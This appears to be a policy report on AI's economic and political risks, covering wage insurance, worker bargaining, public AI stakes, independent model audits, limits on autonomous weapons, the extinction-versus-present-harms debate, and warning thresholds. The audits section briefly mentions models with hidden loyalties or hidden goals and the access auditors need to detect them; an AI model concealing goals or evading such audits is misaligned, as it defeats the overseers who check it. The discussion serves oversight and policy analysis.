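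Wage insurance helps people who find new work at lower pay. An American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid people aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, usually capped at $10,000 in total. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would have reached that cap after one year. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that the programme raised employment in the short run, while Anthropic notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Officials would find it hard to limit such a scheme to people who lost jobs because of AI, since they often could not tell who those people were. Martha Gimbel, in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, prefers general support because nobody knows which workers AI will hurt.

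### Stronger bargaining for workers

The Economic Policy Institute calls stronger bargaining power for workers the best "AI policy". Some of the best evidence comes from German works councils. Employees elect these councils, which can veto dismissals unless a labour court overrules them. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. In plants with a council, robots made production workers about four percentage points more likely to keep their jobs. Councils also raised the pay of older workers and those doing routine manual tasks by about 3.5%, mainly by preventing pay cuts.

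Councils did not stop firms from buying robots. Firms with councils bought better robots, trained more of their staff and had faster productivity growth afterwards. However, councils improved job security only where the firm could easily have hired replacements, because firms that struggled to hire kept their workers anyway. Councils also protect existing staff, but the clearest sign of harm in the United States is that firms are hiring fewer beginners.

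Industry-wide agreements can set minimum pay for beginners too. *Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure* (Jäger, Naidu and Schoefer, 2024) reports that union agreements cover 12% of US workers, compared with an average of 62% across the countries in its data. Countries with wider coverage have less unequal pay, but the direct effect on covered workers explains little of this pattern, so other causes may matter more.

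The main drawback of bargaining is that higher pay can reduce employment. In Portugal, the government used to extend agreements to firms that had not signed them, which made low wages more equal but also eliminated jobs. Employers that can use AI instead of people may cut even more jobs when pay rises. Bargaining is therefore most useful while firms still need workers, who could use it to win company shares as well as higher pay.

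### Taxes and public stakes in AI

A higher tax on capital gives the government a larger part of AI's profits, while a public stake gives citizens part ownership of the companies. Dynan and colleagues see two advantages in ownership. First, a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, but selling off a public fund would meet more resistance. Second, companies work hard to reduce their taxes so that they can pay their shareholders more, and those shareholders would include the public.

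A public fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. Paying 330 million people $1,000 a year costs $330 billion, which would require an $11 trillion fund paying out 3% a year. A basic income of $15,000 would cost more than $5 trillion a year, almost as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. At the same rate, that would require a fund of about $167 trillion, far more than all American companies are worth today.

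Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, so a public fund does not guarantee that people will be paid.

Opponents of higher capital taxes point out that these taxes discourage investment and that capital can move abroad. Opponents of public funds fear politicians would use them to reward favoured companies. Individual accounts would limit that danger, but some people would invest badly or sell too early. Anthropic proposes expanding the accounts the US government already opens for newborns and funding them partly with shares in AI companies.

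Timing is a strong reason to start small now. Dynan and colleagues warn that if AI makes a few owners much richer, those owners may become powerful enough to block such measures later. They suggest modest share purchases, or a law that starts the purchases when capital's share of income passes a set level, which they do not specify.

### Independent audits

An auditor can test an AI model for dangerous abilities, look for hidden loyalties and check who can give it special instructions. The same checks help against misuse, loss of control and coups. The earlier experiment with a hidden goal suggests that auditors need access to a model's weights or training data.

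It also matters who chooses and pays the auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Under the voluntary White House accord, AI companies choose and hire their own auditors.

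Auditing is cheap by the industry's standards. A hundred auditors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about half a per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter of 2026. The main objection is that auditors can only report problems, so they need a regulator or court that can stop a company from using a dangerous model. Governments could also audit automated benefit decisions by having people recheck a random sample of refusals.

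### Limits on who may command automated force

A law could require a named person to approve every lethal attack, ban autonomous weapons from policing, and require officials outside the leader's control to approve any use of armed robots inside the country. Manufacturers could build these approval requirements into the software. If three officials must agree and each has an independent 50% chance of approving an illegal order, the chance that all three approve it is 12.5%. This protection would not work if the leader could replace the officials with loyalists.

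There is little direct evidence about such laws, because few governments have armed robots that a law could restrict. In 2022, San Francisco's legislators voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in emergencies, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. Exceptions to a law can matter more than the rule itself. For example, a US law of 1878 generally bars the army from ordinary policing, but another law lets the president use troops against an insurrection.

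These limits cost little money but could slow an army down against a faster enemy. Applying the strictest rules only at home avoids most of that disadvantage. A ruler willing to commit a massacre would probably also break the law, but would first have to remove the safeguards, which would warn other people and give officers, engineers and judges a legal reason to refuse.

### Whether extreme scenarios distract from present harms

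Many critics think warnings about human extinction help AI companies avoid regulation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender point to wrongful arrests, wage theft, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argue that companies draw regulators' attention to imaginary disasters and then make toothless voluntary commitments. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares this with the tobacco industry, which responded to evidence against cigarettes by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies talk about future risks instead.

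*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings that AI threatens humanity make the public care less about its present harms. The three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

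The table shows how reading about threats to humanity changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to threaten humanity (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Seriousness of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

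\* Could be due to chance, after adjusting for the number of tests.

The adjustment matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% standard, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects in that many tests. The fall of 0.42 is the only result here that supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the adjusted standard. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than to threaten humanity.

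This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about politics, because participants could rate every harm as serious, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also cannot show the effects of years of lobbying.

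Extreme risks have attracted money and political attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, which works on these risks, as well as the 2023 British AI summit and a California safety bill. This doesn't show that present harms lost out, because the donor might not have spent the money on them otherwise. The California bill also fits the critics' theory poorly. It was largely about catastrophic risks, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. A better test would use lobbying records, grants and legislative calendars to see whether work on present harms fell when attention to extinction rose.

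Campaigners have a different reason to avoid talk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has not led people to take lasting political action, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more.

### Preparing too little for rare disasters

Ignoring unlikely disasters can be just as harmful. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

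Price suggests accepting a risk of no more than about 1 in 10 million from AI that could kill everyone, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. The best guess for the extermination scenario, 1 in 6,000, is far above that limit. However, his rule shows which dangers deserve investigation, not how much to spend on each. It also relies on listening to experts. Many leading AI researchers have warned about loss of control, but no comparable group has warned that an elite will exterminate everyone else.

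A committee of the British House of Lords took both worries seriously. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called fears of human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract from immediate problems. But it did not rule out catastrophe, and it noted the lack of early-warning signs.

### Signs that should change the priority of extermination

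A sign is informative if it is much more common when the danger is real than when it is not. In the worked ranking, a sign that made extermination about seven times as likely would bring it level with misuse and loss of control. Nobody can measure such ratios for an event that has never happened, so this list relies on judgement. The signs matter most in countries with the most capable AI.

| Sign that should raise the priority | Why it matters | What would not count |
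|---|---|---|
| Police or soldiers use weapons that choose and kill people at home without human approval. | Fewer people can refuse an order. | Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb-carrying robot in 2016, but officers chose the target and controlled the robot. |
| A government with automated forces cancels a national election or ignores the result. | Voters can no longer remove the person who commands the weapons. | Britain postponed elections during the Second World War with cross-party support and held one in 1945. |
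| A government excludes a group from food aid, health care or citizenship. | It may no longer accept any duty to keep those people alive. | A general budget cut, which belongs under austerity |
| National leaders call people without work parasites and propose getting rid of them. | This is direct evidence of a motive, the least certain step. | One businessman's insult |
| Robots repair, fuel and supply an army without human crews. | Technicians can no longer stop it. | A factory that runs at night without staff |

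These signs may appear long before any killing. Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law excluded most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the army killed thousands of them in 2017. Any one sign can have an innocent explanation, so two or more in the same country deserve much more attention than one.

Other events should lower the priority:

- A leader who commands automated forces loses an election and leaves office.
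- A court forbids the use of armed robots at home, and the government obeys.
- Outside inspectors confirm that military AI refuses illegal orders, even from the head of state.
- Most people own a share of AI's profits that the government cannot easily take away.
- Armed robots still need large human crews long after AI can do most office work.

### Thresholds for wages and budgets

Signs of economic harm are easier to define, because governments already publish most of the data. In the table, the half-point rise in unemployment comes from the benefit formula described above, and the 59.1% figure is economists' forecast for 2030 if AI progress is rapid. The other thresholds are rough judgements.

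| US measure | Recent level | Raise the priority if | Lower the priority if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, three-month average | Varies | It rises 0.5 points above its low of the past year. | It stays flat for two years while AI use grows. |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% in 2025 | The share falls below 59.1% by 2030. | It falls no faster than ageing alone would explain. |
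| Labour share | 52.8% in mid-2026 | It falls below 50%. | It stays above 54% for two years. |
| Hourly pay in exposed office jobs, relative to others | 4.9% lower by 2025 | The gap reaches 10%. | The gap falls below 2%. |
| Young workers' employment gap in exposed jobs | 19% in June 2026 | The gap reaches 25%. | The gap falls below 10%. |
| Federal revenue as a share of GDP | No trend in six decades | It drops by a point for three years without a tax cut. | It holds steady as the labour share falls. |
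| Benefit refusals that a random recheck finds wrong | Unknown | More than 5% are wrong. | Fewer than 1% are wrong. |

The half-point rule works better with national than with state data. Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors found that when the national rule gave a warning, unemployment rose by at least another point within six months in about half of the state cases and fell in none. State figures are noisier and gave many false alarms. The national rule also gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024, when no recession followed.

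Anthropic proposes larger measures as unemployment rises. At about 5% unemployment, it proposes capital accounts, wage insurance and training. At about 10%, it would extend benefits, help people who never qualified for them and support rules that slow job losses at every firm. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, Anthropic would consider new taxes and a basic income. In a workforce of 165 million, 10% unemployment means 16.5 million people without work, so legislators should write the rules for that well in advance.

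### Mistaking a motive for a plan, and slow harm for no harm

A motive for mass killing doesn't prove that a plan exists, though it is often treated as proof. In Frase's scenario, the rich kill the poor because they fear them, but fear can also lead the rich to make concessions. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Starting to Get Scared*, reports that as public anger grew, Jeff Bezos proposed that the poorer half of American earners pay no federal income tax, and Elon Musk suggested a "universal high income". Wilkins doubts that such proposals are all sincere, and making them commits neither man to anything. Still, we can't predict from fear alone how an elite will act. Evidence of a plan would be orders, budgets, weapons or the removal of officials who might refuse.

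The opposite mistake is to dismiss a harm because it is gradual. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that growing inequality and poorer education could divide societies to the point of catastrophe. That outcome is speculative, but gradual losses can be severe even without a catastrophe. If a worker's pay grows by 1% a year instead of 2%, the difference after one year is only about 1%. After 25 years, someone who started on $72,000 earns about $92,000 instead of $118,000, or about 22% less.
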